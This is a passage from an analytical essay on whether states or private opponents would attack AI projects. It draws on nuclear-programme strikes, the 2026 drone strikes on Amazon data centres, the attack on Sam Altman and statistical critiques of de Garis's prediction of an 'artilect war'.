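*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by a RAND researcher, questions whether a threat to attack would be credible. It argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. It also argues that neither would know enough about the other's progress to justify a war, partly because there is no obvious stage of AI development at which to attack.

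The red line closest to the original argument is AI research that runs without people, which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang feared would lead to a sudden leap. By Amodei's account, AI systems were already helping to build better ones in September 2026, and no government bombed an AI project. It would be hard to say how much human help has to disappear before a project crosses the line.

A project's progress is also hard to see. Rendall and colleagues note that AI cannot be counted the way planes or missiles can, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. Even inspectors inside a data centre would struggle to tell what its computers were doing, and a foreign spy agency would know less than the inspectors.

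The most damaging objection may be that the target can recover, because this affects every attack that works. A trained model is a file that its owner can copy and store elsewhere, and the researchers remember their methods. An attacker might therefore gain only a delay. If it had to attack three times to get the effect it expected from one attack, its loss from attacking in the example would rise from 20 to 60, twice the loss that the attack prevents at q = 0.6.

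Better security could also make MAIM more dangerous, according to *Against racing to AGI* (2025). If builders protected their projects well against hacking and other covert sabotage, rivals could threaten them only with missiles. Companies have good reasons to improve their security, since thieves and terrorists may want their models too. But each improvement removes one of the milder responses that gradual escalation depends on.

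Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja defended MAIM later in 2025. Patell and Guest quote their claim that "states cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI [artificial superintelligence] against them". Fearon's commitment problem and the obstacles that Patell and Guest found both support this claim. But even if promises may fail for this reason, threats would not necessarily work better. The proposed inspections would partly answer the objection about visibility, but they would also require much of the trust that MAIM is supposed to replace.

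The uncertainty that critics complain about could help deterrence, because a government that does not know how its rival would react might slow down to be safe. Deterrence works best when rivals can easily reach a project and the project's own government does not consider it vital. It works less well when leaders believe that the winner of the race wins everything, as Trump told the United Nations.

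American researchers are increasingly looking for ways to survive such a race without relying on sabotage. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend that, regardless of who leads, the US make its AI industry harder to cripple and prepare defences against a rival's AI weapons. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends that the US government announce how it would respond to the theft of American models or attacks on the sites that run them, for example with sanctions, and describes the lack of such a policy as a significant gap. Both proposals would protect American projects from the kind of attack that MAIM depends on, so Washington's advisers are far from agreeing that each side should leave itself open to sabotage.

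### Attacks on nuclear programmes

The best evidence about what governments do comes from nuclear weapons programs. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) collects every known case between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. A separate survey, Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, counts more than a dozen attacks since 1941 on nuclear sites or materials in countries without nuclear weapons.

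Fuhrmann and Kreps found that states were more likely to attack a country's nuclear program, or consider attacking it, when they felt highly threatened by that country. The threat was greater if the two had fought before, if the country building the bomb was a dictatorship, or if their foreign policies were far apart. Fear of military retaliation or international condemnation did little to deter attacks.

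This last result is weak evidence against the argument that China and the United States deter each other, because the targets were mostly countries that could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. *Military attacks on nuclear facilities* recounts that the Kennedy administration considered attacking China's programme before China's first nuclear test, but held back. The Soviet Union also considered an attack in 1969, when China already had the bomb, and held back. The record therefore shows that states will risk a conventional response, but it gives little reason to think they would risk a nuclear one.

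Many of the attacks also took place during existing wars. The two researchers wrote on the website Good Authority that their cases include Allied strikes on Germany and attacks during the Iran–Iraq War and the 1991 Gulf War. A country already at war has little more to lose by bombing one more site. An article published by Harvard's Belfer Center lists only three attacks aimed specifically at nuclear infrastructure: in occupied Norway in 1942–43, in Iraq in 1981 and in Syria in 2007. According to the article, the attackers chose enemies they suspected of starting a programme, rather than those about to get a weapon. The 2025 strikes on Iran did not fit that pattern, because Iran already had uranium enriched close to weapons grade.

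### Did bombing Iraq's reactor help?

In June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that was not yet running. Israel's government said that Saddam Hussein would have used it to produce plutonium for bombs. Iraq had no nuclear weapon when the United States and its allies attacked ten years later, and defenders of the raid give it much of the credit.

Critics, including the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, argue that the raid made matters worse. Before it, Iraq had no organised effort to build a bomb, the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium, and French technicians and international inspectors would have been watching. Afterwards, Saddam ordered a secret weapons programme based on enriched uranium, with far more money and staff. By 1991 the programme was fairly close to producing a bomb, and foreign intelligence agencies had missed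 most of it.

Both sides accept that the raid ended Iraq's easiest route to plutonium and that the secret programme grew after it. They disagree about what Saddam would have done otherwise. If he would have used the reactor for a bomb anyway, the raid delayed him, but if he was undecided, it may have persuaded him to seek one. Critics would say that π in the formula was negative. Suppose Iraq's chance of getting a bomb was 0.3 before the raid and 0.4 after it. The raid would then have increased the danger it was meant to reduce by a third, before counting any other harm or expense.

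Israel's 2007 raid on Syria had a clearer result. It destroyed a suspected reactor that Syria had built in secret, and Syria neither retaliated nor rebuilt it. The programme seems to have depended on one building and foreign help, so Syria had little to start again with. The country also fell into civil war within four years.

### Killing scientists

Some states have attacked people as well as buildings. Researchers at Georgia Tech found that at least four countries had targeted scientists working on nine national nuclear programmes. They counted captures, threats, injuries and killings, starting with the race to seize German scientists in the Second World War. The United States and Israel have allegedly carried out the most such attacks.

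Between 2010 and 2012, assassins in Iran killed four scientists linked to nuclear work. In November 2020, another attack killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, whom Western officials considered the head of Iran's earlier weapons research. Iran blamed Israel for the killings. Israel said it killed more than a dozen scientists during its attack on Iran in June 2025.

The assassinations removed experienced people and probably frightened others, but Iran's uranium enrichment kept growing. Within days of Fakhrizadeh's death, the Iranian parliament passed a law that required Iran to produce more highly enriched uranium and restricted inspections. Other causes contributed to the growth, especially Trump's 2018 withdrawal from the agreement that had limited the programme, so nobody can say how fast enrichment would have grown without the killings.

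Killing AI researchers would probably achieve even less. The leading companies have thousands of technical staff, and researchers publish or share many of their methods. The researchers are civilians, most of them working on commercial products, and murdering them would be a crime. It could also persuade their government to protect and fund the survivors.

### The strikes on Iran since June 2025

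Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025. American aircraft joined on 22 June and hit three sites, including a plant that Iran had built inside a mountain at Fordow. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent when the attacks started. That would be enough for roughly ten bombs if Iran enriched it further, to about 90 percent.

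Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear programme. A leaked first assessment by the Pentagon's intelligence agency estimated a delay of a few months, while a Pentagon spokesman later said one to two years. The head of the IAEA, Rafael Grossi, thought Iran could be enriching some uranium again within months. All agreed that the damage to the plants was serious, but the delay also depended on what survived and what Iran's leaders decided to do next.

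The attackers could not show that they had destroyed the uranium. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in July, and in the following months inspectors could not confirm where the material was. So the strikes reduced Iran's capabilities but also made its activities harder to monitor. In the formula's terms, they probably lowered q for a time and made the next estimate of q less reliable.

About eight months later, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again and killed its supreme leader, as AFP's *Drones hit Amazon data centers, facility in Gulf amid US-Israel-Iran war* (2026) reports. This second attack suggests that a state that uses force to delay a determined rival may have to fight more than once. It does not prove that the 2025 strikes failed, because the new war had wider aims than the nuclear programme.

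### How far does the comparison hold?

| | Nuclear weapons programme | Advanced AI project |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce ingredient | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Advanced chips and electricity |
| Where it is | Usually a few special sites | Many data centres, some abroad |
| What an attack may miss | Hidden material, knowledge | Copies of the model, knowledge |
| Sign of danger | Level of enrichment, a weapon test | No agreed sign |
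| Peaceful uses of the site | Power, medicine, research | Most of the digital economy |
| Likely retaliation | Usually conventional | Possibly nuclear, if the target is American or Chinese |

The comparison holds best for a project that needs one enormous site and cannot easily replace its chips. Replacing them would be especially slow for a country under export controls. Such a site is also hard to hide or bury. A successful attack might then delay the project by a year or more, as the loss of a nuclear plant can.

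An attack fails where builders can spread the work or finish it quickly. Uranium buried under a collapsed mountain stays in one place until its owner digs it out, but a company can keep copies of a trained model in several countries. Data centres also serve banks, hospitals and shops, so an attacker would harm far more civilians than by striking a nuclear site, and would find it harder to claim it had hit a weapons programme.

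A country that tests a nuclear weapon usually becomes safe from this kind of attack, so its enemies have to attack before the test. Rendall and colleagues doubt that governments would recognise the equivalent moment for AI. A rival might attack long before there was anything to fear, or realise too late that it had missed its chance.

Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war. China claims the island as its own, and AI builders everywhere depend on its chips. War could break out without either side choosing to bomb a data centre, because they already have a dispute over Taiwan and AI would make the island more valuable to both.

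### Iran's drones and Amazon's data centres

Armed forces have already attacked data centres. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones struck two Amazon facilities in the United Arab Emirates, and a third, in Bahrain, was damaged the same morning, according to RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* reports that the attacks disrupted banking, payments, ride sharing and food delivery. Amazon's services in both countries still had problems at least ten days later, according to *Iranian drone strikes disrupt AWS data centers in UAE and Bahrain*.

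Accounts of the damage to the Bahrain site differ. RUSI, a British defence institute, attributes it to debris from a nearby strike, and Amazon, in a statement reported by AFP, similarly described a drone strike "in close proximity". The Daily Perspective's *Data Centres Become Targets as Digital Infrastructure Enters Middle East Conflict* (2026) reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed to have targeted the facility because it hosted work for the US military. The Guards may have claimed a near miss as a success, or Amazon may not have known what the drone was aimed at.

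Iran was retaliating against the United States and its partners during a war, and the Guards objected to what the American military was doing with the servers. Stopping AI development was not the stated reason in either case. The military's activity on the servers may have included AI, since it used Amazon's cloud to run an unclassified version of Anthropic's model Claude. But disrupting an enemy's use of an existing model is different from preventing someone from building a better one.

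Some reports said these may have been the first wartime attacks on data centres. That is probably true only of data centres run by large commercial cloud companies, because Microsoft reported in 2022 that a Russian missile had hit a Ukrainian government data centre early in the invasion. No state is publicly known to have struck a data centre to halt an AI project. Covert sabotage is harder to rule out, because both the attacker and the victim might keep it secret.

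The Gulf strikes show that distance from the main rivals offers little protection. Kahn (2026), in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, observed that the cloud has a physical location that a drone can hit. An attack on an American company's building in a third country is also less likely to bring nuclear retaliation than one on American soil. Companies that put their largest AI sites in such countries may get cheap power and quick permits, but they lower c for anyone who wants to attack.

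### Planning for a strike on China

*Superpowers and AGI*, published in August 2026 by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposes a simulation in which government officials would work out when and how to keep China from building artificial general intelligence. According to a South China Morning Post report quoted in *Quick Luddite Notes*, the paper's author, Jacob Stokes, a former White House official, said that agencies should begin working out what intelligence findings would justify extreme measures, including espionage and military strikes on Chinese data centres.

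The proposal caused alarm. OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an automated summary in a database of AI incidents, describes it as widely criticised and notes that no attack had occurred. Stokes was proposing to prepare for a decision about whether to strike, and an exercise might well convince officials that a strike would fail. But Chinese planners have to consider that it might convince those officials that a strike would succeed.

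The same report finds that human-level AI is becoming a higher priority for the Chinese government but does not guide Chinese AI work as it guides Silicon Valley's, and perhaps never will. Rendall and colleagues likewise see little sign that China is racing to superintelligence. On this evidence q is low for a Chinese project, so an American strike would prevent little, and Washington has good reason to wait. China has more to fear from American companies, which are ahead and openly want to build such machines, but attacking them would mean attacking a country with thousands of nuclear warheads.

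## Have private opponents attacked builders, and will they?

Private opponents have attacked builders a few times, but nobody has died in an attack on an AI company. In the most serious case, prosecutors say a man tried to kill OpenAI's Sam Altman in April 2026, and his writings suggest that he feared AI would wipe out humanity. This is close to de Garis's prediction that, before any ban, assassins would target company chiefs and arsonists would target their buildings. He also expected organised Terran hate groups, but the groups that campaign hardest against superintelligence in 2026 forbid violence, and one reported its own co-founder to the police.

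### Attacks on scientists before AI

Theodore Kaczynski, a former mathematics professor, carried out the longest bombing campaign against modern technology. Between 1978 and 1995 his 16 bombs killed three people and injured 23. The dead were the owner of a computer shop, an advertising executive and a timber lobbyist, and the injured included a geneticist and the Yale computer scientist David Gelernter. *The Washington Post* printed Kaczynski's 35,000-word essay in 1995 after he promised to stop killing if it was published. In it he argued that industrial technology destroys human freedom and that people should bring down the whole industrial system. He also warned that people might depend so heavily on intelligent machines that they could not switch them off. His brother recognised the ideas and went to the FBI. Kaczynski pleaded guilty in 1998 and died in prison in 2023.

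Kaczynski's bombs had no visible effect on research. Computing and genetics both grew enormously during those years, and Gelernter went back to work. But the bombs did win Kaczynski readers. In 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, quoted the passage about machines in a famous essay that asked scientists to give up some dangerous research. Joy called Kaczynski criminally insane. Researchers did not take Joy's advice.

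In August 2011 a bomb injured two academics at a campus of the Monterrey Institute of Technology, near Mexico City. A group whose name means roughly "Individuals Tending towards the Wild" claimed the attack. Its members admired Kaczynski and feared that nanotechnology, engineering at the scale of molecules, would produce self-copying machines that would overrun the planet. Of the motives in the older cases, this is the closest to that of de Garis's Terrans. Universities tightened their security, but nanotechnology research in Mexico continued.

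In May 2012 gunmen in Genoa shot Roberto Adinolfi, the chief executive of the nuclear engineering company Ansaldo Nucleare, in the leg. An anarchist group claimed the shooting and warned of a European Fukushima, and a court convicted two men the next year. Italians had voted overwhelmingly against nuclear power in a referendum eleven months before the shooting, so the attackers had no domestic nuclear programme to stop. The company continued to work on reactors abroad.

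Intimidation has made some scientists abandon their research. Dario Ringach, a neurobiologist in Los Angeles, gave up experiments on monkeys in 2006 after animal-rights activists harassed his family and others tried to firebomb a colleague's home. He later defended animal research in public, and other laboratories continued it. An AI researcher might well leave the field for the same reason, but a large company could replace most of those who left.

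### April 2026

Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, is accused of attacking Altman. According to the Department of Justice's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), he threw a firebomb at Altman's San Francisco home, then went to OpenAI's headquarters, struck the glass doors with a chair and said he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Nobody was hurt. Police found him with a document that called for killing AI executives and investors. The document referred to "our impending extinction", according to The Advocate's *Texas suspect charged in firebombing*.

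Federal prosecutors charged him with attempting to destroy property with explosives, which carries 5 to 20 years in prison, and with possessing an unregistered firearm. Gold (2026) reported in *Suspect in attack at Sam Altman’s house charged with attempted murder* that California's charges include the attempted murder of Altman and of a security guard. Maxwell (2026) reported in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* that police were investigating in June whether someone had helped him.

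He has pleaded not guilty. In July his lawyer said he had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time of the attack, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). A judge set a preliminary hearing for August. In late October, the Brazilian magazine Exame's *O sentimento anti-IA pode se tornar uma nova fonte de terrorismo?* (2026) still mentioned his pleas but no verdict.

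Illness and fear of extinction could both have played a part, since a person in psychosis can build a delusion around a real public worry. He had been posting about the subject online before the attack under the name "Butlerian Jihadist", according to eWeek's *Sam Altman Attack Suspect Warned AI Could ‘Lead to Human Extinction’*. The name comes from the crusade against thinking machines in Frank Herbert's *Dune* novels. His posts became more urgent in the months before the attack, and in one he wrote that it was time to act.

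Four days before the attack on Altman's home, someone fired 13 shots at the front door of Ron Gibson, a city-county councillor in Indianapolis, while he and his eight-year-old son were asleep. A note at the scene said "NO DATA CENTERS". A city commission had just rezoned land in Gibson's district for a $500 million data centre. Gibson supported the project, which residents opposed because of its water use, power use and pollution. If the note gives the real motive, the attacker was trying to punish a politician for supporting a local building project, and nothing suggests a fear of superintelligence.

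Threats have been more common than attacks. *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, *The Wall Street Journal*, 2026) reported that San Francisco police had responded to several threats against employees of Anthropic and OpenAI. The table lists the incidents of April 2026.

| Target | Reported event | Apparent motive | Legal position | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
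| Ron Gibson, councillor | Shots at his home | A local data centre | No arrest by late October | Exame |
| Sam Altman and OpenAI's headquarters | Firebomb, attempted break-in | Fear of extinction; the defence cites psychosis | Charged, pleaded not guilty | Department of Justice, ABC7 San Francisco |
| Street outside Altman's home | A shot from a moving car, two days later | Unknown | Two arrests on suspicion of negligent discharge | The Advocate |
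| An Anthropic executive | A man in the lobby said the executive was going to be killed | Unclear; he said he wanted to warn someone | No arrest | Ellis and colleagues |
| Children of Anthropic employees | Online threat, allegedly by a job applicant who used a false name | Personal grievance over an alleged theft | Allegation only | Ellis and colleagues |

Fear of extinction seems a likely motive in only one of the five cases. Other opponents have damaged equipment for different reasons. By early September, vandals had destroyed more than 240 of Flock Safety's cameras, which use AI to read number plates. White supremacists in Michigan and Texas have added antisemitic slogans to the campaign against data centres.

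The shooting and firebomb attacks on Gibson and Altman seem to have been carried out by people with no connection to each other. In *Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?*, a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, McCabe (2026) classes both attacks as terrorism because the attackers apparently meant to kill and to intimidate a wider public. According to Exame, the study found no link between the attacks, no organisation behind them and no sign that the attackers inspired one another. The Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* likewise cautions that two incidents do not establish a unified movement.

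### What the opposition groups do about violence

In November 2025, five months before the attack on Altman, Stop AI co-founder Sam Kirchner allegedly assaulted another member who had refused to give him access to the group's money, and made statements renouncing nonviolence. The group expelled him, told the police that he might be a danger to AI developers, and warned the security departments of the large AI companies, according to its statement in *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*. The group said it knew of no specific threat.

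OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after hearing that a Stop AI activist might want to harm its employees, as Futurism's *OpenAI Locks Down Office After Violent Threat* describes. Kirchner had disappeared by then. He was still missing in mid-April, according to Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026).

Stop AI told CNN that Moreno-Gama had asked on its online forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and that he stopped posting after someone told him it would. PauseAI wants a pause in the development of advanced AI until safety measures catch up. Its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) condemned all violence, intimidation and harassment, and said Moreno-Gama had joined the group's public chat server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. He held no role in the group.

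These groups have an interest in distancing themselves from an attacker, so their descriptions of him deserve some caution. Stop AI's treatment of Kirchner is better evidence. The group warned potential targets before anyone had attacked a company, which terrorist organisations don't usually do, and it damaged its own reputation by acting.

Rules like these have limits. If a group throws out a member who talks of violence, it loses sight of him and the chance to talk him out of it. When Moreno-Gama went silent after his question, it may have seemed at the time that the rules had worked.

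### Do warnings of extinction encourage attacks?

De Garis imagined Terrans who would rather kill a few million Cosmists than let billions of people die. Critics of the AI safety movement worry that somebody will use the same reasoning to justify killing a single executive. They say a listener who believes that a company is about to kill everyone may conclude that murder is self-defence. Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric* used the Kirchner case to argue that people need to confront how abstract fears of technology turn into threats against those who build it. Altman also asked for calmer language after the attack on his home, according to Dawn's *US prosecutors say OpenAI firebomber was trying to kill boss Sam Altman*.

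Other experts blame the builders' own publicity. They say people can become desperate when they keep hearing that AI is inevitable and will disrupt their lives (Combs, 2026, *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say*). AI's supporters have made moral accusations too, as when Andreessen compared slowing AI to murder.

People who warn of extinction reply that a true warning stays true even if someone who hears it turns violent. If an engineer correctly says that a dam is about to burst, and someone then attacks the dam's owner, the people below still need to know. This reply justifies giving the warning but doesn't settle how to word it. Critics have a much stronger case against an engineer who calls the owner a mass murderer whom nobody will stop than against one who describes the danger and explains how to get the dam repaired.

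Killing an executive would not stop the work, so even someone certain that superintelligence would kill everyone would have no reason to think an assassination would prevent it. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, nearly all the staff threatened within days to move to Microsoft and continue there, and he was back in less than a week. Several other companies are building similar models.

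Belief in the danger is a very poor predictor of violence. In the ABC poll, a third of American adults, or nearly 90 million people, saw a high risk of extinction, and prosecutors have charged one man with an attack apparently based on that fear. But the critics would be right if warnings led to even a few extra attacks, and polls would not detect an effect that small. One case, in which the defence blames psychosis, cannot settle the matter. Kaczynski began his campaign decades before public warnings about superintelligence, so attacks could still happen without them.

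### Does violence help or harm a cause?

In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006. The mainly nonviolent ones succeeded 53 percent of the time and the violent ones 26 percent. Chenoweth and Stephan attribute much of the difference to the number of participants. Far more people will join a march than an armed group, and a large movement is more likely to win over the soldiers and officials a government depends on.

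The campaigns in this study aimed to topple a government, drive out an occupier or create a new state, so the percentages do not apply to a campaign against a technology. Movements may also turn to violence because their situation is already hopeless, which would make violence look less effective than it is. Nonviolence has also become less reliable. Chenoweth later found that fewer than 34 percent of nonviolent revolutions since 2010 had succeeded, though only 8 percent of violent ones had.

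Small groups that attack civilians achieve their goals even less often. In *Why Terrorism Does Not Work* (2006), Max Abrahms looked at 28 groups that the United States listed as terrorist organisations and found they had achieved only 3 of their 42 policy goals. He argued that people who see civilians attacked conclude that the attackers want to destroy their society, whatever the attackers demand.

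A violent fringe might still help the moderates by making them look reasonable, which researchers call a radical flank effect. Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested this in 2022 with online experiments on about 2,800 people, using the animal-rights and climate movements. Participants supported a moderate group more if they had also read about a radical one that used tactics such as property destruction or violence. But the experiments measured support just after people read a short description, so they don't show how people would respond to months of news about a real killing.

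Evidence from real protests is mixed. Omar Wasow (2020) studied Black protest in the United States in the 1960s and found that nonviolent protests won white voters for the Democrats, while violent ones probably moved between 1.5 and 7.9 percent of white voters to the Republicans in 1968. Ryan Enos and colleagues (2019) found that local voters became more willing to spend money on public schools after the 1992 Los Angeles riot. But riots involve thousands of people with a shared grievance, so both studies are uncertain guides to the effect of a firebombing by one man.

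The attack on Altman seems to have changed American opinion very little, since the share of people who thought AI was moving too fast was almost the same in February and September. Opponents gained nothing visible from it and risked losing support. Their main strength is the number of people who agree with them, including some of the AI companies' employees. Employees are less likely to join a movement that their colleagues associate with attempts to kill them.

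### Which side the government takes

American officials responded to the attack by promising to protect the industry. The FBI's acting chief in San Francisco said the bureau would not tolerate threats against "our nation's innovation leaders". The federal prosecutor there said he would treat the case as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that Moreno-Gama meant to change public policy or coerce officials.

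The government is trying to imprison an alleged attacker of an AI company while leaving the company free to keep building, which is the reverse of suppressing builders. Britain did much the same when textile workers known as Luddites smashed machinery in the 1810s. In 1812 Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death, and the government sent thousands of soldiers to the affected counties, while the machines continued to spread. A government can punish attackers and also restrict builders, but the attacks themselves give it no obvious reason to restrict builders.

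Protection can turn into surveillance of peaceful critics. The journalist Dan Boguslaw examined more than 1,000 pages of unpublished reports from the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security and regional police intelligence centres, and found that these agencies were adopting the category of "anti-technology extremists". He told Hedges in *How the Trump Admin. Is Expanding the Definition of ‘Terrorism’* that peaceful protesters could easily do some of the things the agencies treat as suspicious. Both men are strong critics of the security agencies, which would presumably describe the reports' purpose differently.

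Companies are taking their own precautions. According to AlterNet's *Americans are fighting rapid technological change*, SpaceX paid Musk's private security firm $4 million in a year, double the amount two years earlier, and large AI companies are hiring counterterrorism experts. In September, Krištopaitytė (2026) reported in *Anthropic is developing a surveillance system to track anti-AI activists* that Anthropic was building a system to follow anti-AI activism. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism, warned in the AlterNet article that mass surveillance of peaceful protesters could push more of them towards violence.

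### Are more attacks likely?

More isolated attacks seem likely, because one person can carry out an attack and a growing number of people have some grievance against AI. *Beyond Misuse*, an April 2026 article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, argues that AI creates conditions that have often preceded political violence, for instance by reordering labour markets. The argument is theoretical, and many societies have gone through such changes without a terrorist campaign. Protests against nuclear power during the Cold War stayed mostly peaceful despite some destruction of property.

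An organised campaign would probably need people to lose faith in peaceful methods. McCabe gives the example of South Africa, where members of the African National Congress took up sabotage in 1961, after police killed protesters at Sharpeville and the government banned the Congress. Opponents of AI are far from that position, since they can vote, sue and sponsor bills, and have recently won local elections. They might become more desperate if they kept winning majorities and nothing changed. McCabe recommends watching for attackers who copy one another and for groups that openly endorse violence.

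If an assassin killed the head of an AI company, one of de Garis's predictions would come true, but a ban would not necessarily be closer. He predicts that a serious machine accident, rather than the killings, will bring about the ban.

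## How likely is a war that kills billions?

The war that de Garis called "almost certain" looks very unlikely. He estimated its death toll by extrapolating from three earlier wars, which are too few and too unusual to support the estimate. His scenario requires slow progress near the human level, bans that arrive in time, and builders who can fight states on equal terms. So far there is little sign of any of these. A war between nuclear powers could kill billions without these conditions, and AI could be one of its causes.

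### A line through three wars

The graph in de Garis's 2008 paper rises from the Napoleonic Wars (1 million deaths) through the First World War (20 million) and the Second (50 to 100 million) to the artilect war, marked "Billions". He called this toll "gigadeath" and considered it typical of any major war late in the twenty-first century. By his count, about 300 million people died for political reasons in the twentieth century, so a single war would have to kill several times that number to reach billions.

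He gave no formula, but the calculation is easy to redo. The toll grew 75-fold in 130 years, from 1 million deaths in 1815 to 75 million, the middle of his range, in 1945. A straight line on a logarithmic scale continues that rate of multiplication, so the toll grows by a factor of 75^(145/130), or about 123, between 1945 and 2090. That gives roughly 9 billion deaths, more than the present world population of about 8.3 billion. By 2100 the line reaches 13 billion, well above the number of people the United Nations expects to be alive then.

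The answer depends heavily on where the line starts and how one draws it.

| Starting point | Type of line to 75 million in 1945 | Deaths in 2090 |
|---|---|---|
| Napoleonic Wars, 1 million in 1815 | Logarithmic | About 9 billion |
| Napoleonic Wars, 5 million in 1815 | Logarithmic | About 1.5 billion |
| Taiping Rebellion, 20 million in 1864 | Logarithmic | About 800 million |
| Napoleonic Wars, 1 million in 1815 | Ordinary, adding the same number each year | About 160 million |

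Historians' estimates of deaths in the Napoleonic Wars, including civilians, mostly run from 3.5 to 6 million, so 5 million is a better starting point than 1 million. The line then passes through 43 million in 1918, more than double de Garis's figure of 20 million for the First World War. He also left out the Taiping Rebellion, a Chinese civil war half a century earlier that killed at least 20 million people, mostly through hunger and disease.

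The period since 1945 fits de Garis's line worst. On that line, a major war in 2026 would kill about 1.1 billion people, but no war since 1945 has killed even a tenth as many as the Second World War. De Garis could answer that these were not major wars, but if his graph includes only enormous wars, the line could never turn downward.

### Why record wars do not predict the next one

The largest war so far can only be replaced by a larger one, so a graph of record wars slopes upwards even if wars have no tendency to get larger. Suppose someone draws 95 numbers at random from the same distribution. The first is a record by default, the second has a one-in-two chance of exceeding it, the third has a one-in-three chance of exceeding both, and so on. The average number of records is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/95, or about five. We would therefore expect rising points like de Garis's three even without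 any trend.

Political scientists and statisticians who study war estimate this risk from all the wars on record. Aaron Clauset's *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (2018) analysed 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. The sizes of the larger wars followed a power law, in which huge events are rare, but much more common than on a bell curve. Wars ten times as deadly were about 30 percent as common. Clauset found no clear change in this pattern after 1945. The long peace between great powers would have to last another 100 to 140 years before statisticians could tell it from luck.

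Clauset also extended the pattern to a war with a billion battle deaths. His median waiting time was about 1,300 years, which implies a roughly 4 percent chance by 2100. This figure is very rough, since such a war would be about 60 times as deadly as the worst in his data, and the plausible waiting times ran from a few hundred years to more than ten thousand. He also counted only battle deaths, whereas de Garis meant all deaths, but 4 percent is still far from "almost certain".

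In *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2016), Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb studied 2,000 years of conflicts. They concluded that the historical average greatly understates how deadly wars can be, because the worst possible war has probably not happened yet. This supports de Garis in one respect, since nobody can rule out a war far larger than any in the past. But they found no trend in the time between very large wars. Their method also limits a war's deaths to the number of people alive, which de Garis's line does not.

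Other researchers do see changes. Bear Braumoeller (2019), in *Only the Dead*, found that states started conflicts less often after the Cold War, but that wars were no less likely to escalate once they began. Céline Cunen, Nils Lid Hjort and Håvard Mokleiv Nygård (2020) reanalysed the data on wars between states and concluded that the wars had probably become less deadly from about 1950. Experts therefore disagree about whether war has become milder or stayed as dangerous as it was, but neither view supports the prediction that death tolls will keep multiplying until a war kills billions.

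Another weakness in de Garis's argument is that his death toll rests on the assumption that any major war late in the century would kill billions, whatever its cause. If that is right, a war over Taiwan or water would be just as deadly, and artilects would matter only as one more reason to fight. Without that assumption, his argument gives no basis for estimating how many people would die.

### Six steps in a row

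The scenario happens only if progress near the human level is slow, governments ban it, nearly every country joins the ban, some builders defy it and arm themselves, fighting breaks out, and the fighting spreads until billions are dead. This sequence can be improbable even if every step is plausible. If each step has an 80 percent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole sequence has a chance of 0.8^6, or 26 percent. At 50 percent per step, the chance is under 2 percent.

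Calculations like this can also mislead. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican nomination, by assuming a 50 percent chance of surviving each of six stages, but Trump won. Yudkowsky later cited this as an example of what he called the multiple-stage fallacy. People tend to forget that someone who has passed the first few stages is probably stronger than they thought, so the later stages should get higher odds. They also tend to overlook other ways of reaching the same result.

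De Garis made the second point himself. He offered his asteroid colony only as a sample scenario and wrote that there were "many possible routes into the conflict", most of them ending in a major war. If there are n independent routes and each has a chance p, the chance that at least one leads to war is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If five independent routes each have a 26 percent chance of leading to war, the chance that at least one does is 78 percent. If each has a 1.6 percent chance, which is the chance of six 50 percent events all happening, the total is about 8 percent. So this reply can make a large difference to someone who already finds each route fairly likely.

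But de Garis's routes are not independent, because every one requires builders to become strong enough to fight states and the war to spread until billions are dead. If each of these two steps has an 80 percent chance, the total probability of such a war cannot exceed 64 percent, however many routes there are. If builders have only a 5 percent chance of becoming that strong, the total cannot exceed 5 percent. The forecast therefore depends much more on these shared steps than on how many routes people can think of.

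De Garis also took the absence of alien visitors as a hint of the danger. He suggested that most civilisations develop nuclear weapons and artilects at about the same time, and that few survive. But there may be no visitors because intelligent life is rare. He also argued that successful artilects would not bother with radio, so by his own reasoning the galaxy could be just as silent if every civilisation had survived.

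### Could builders fight a state?

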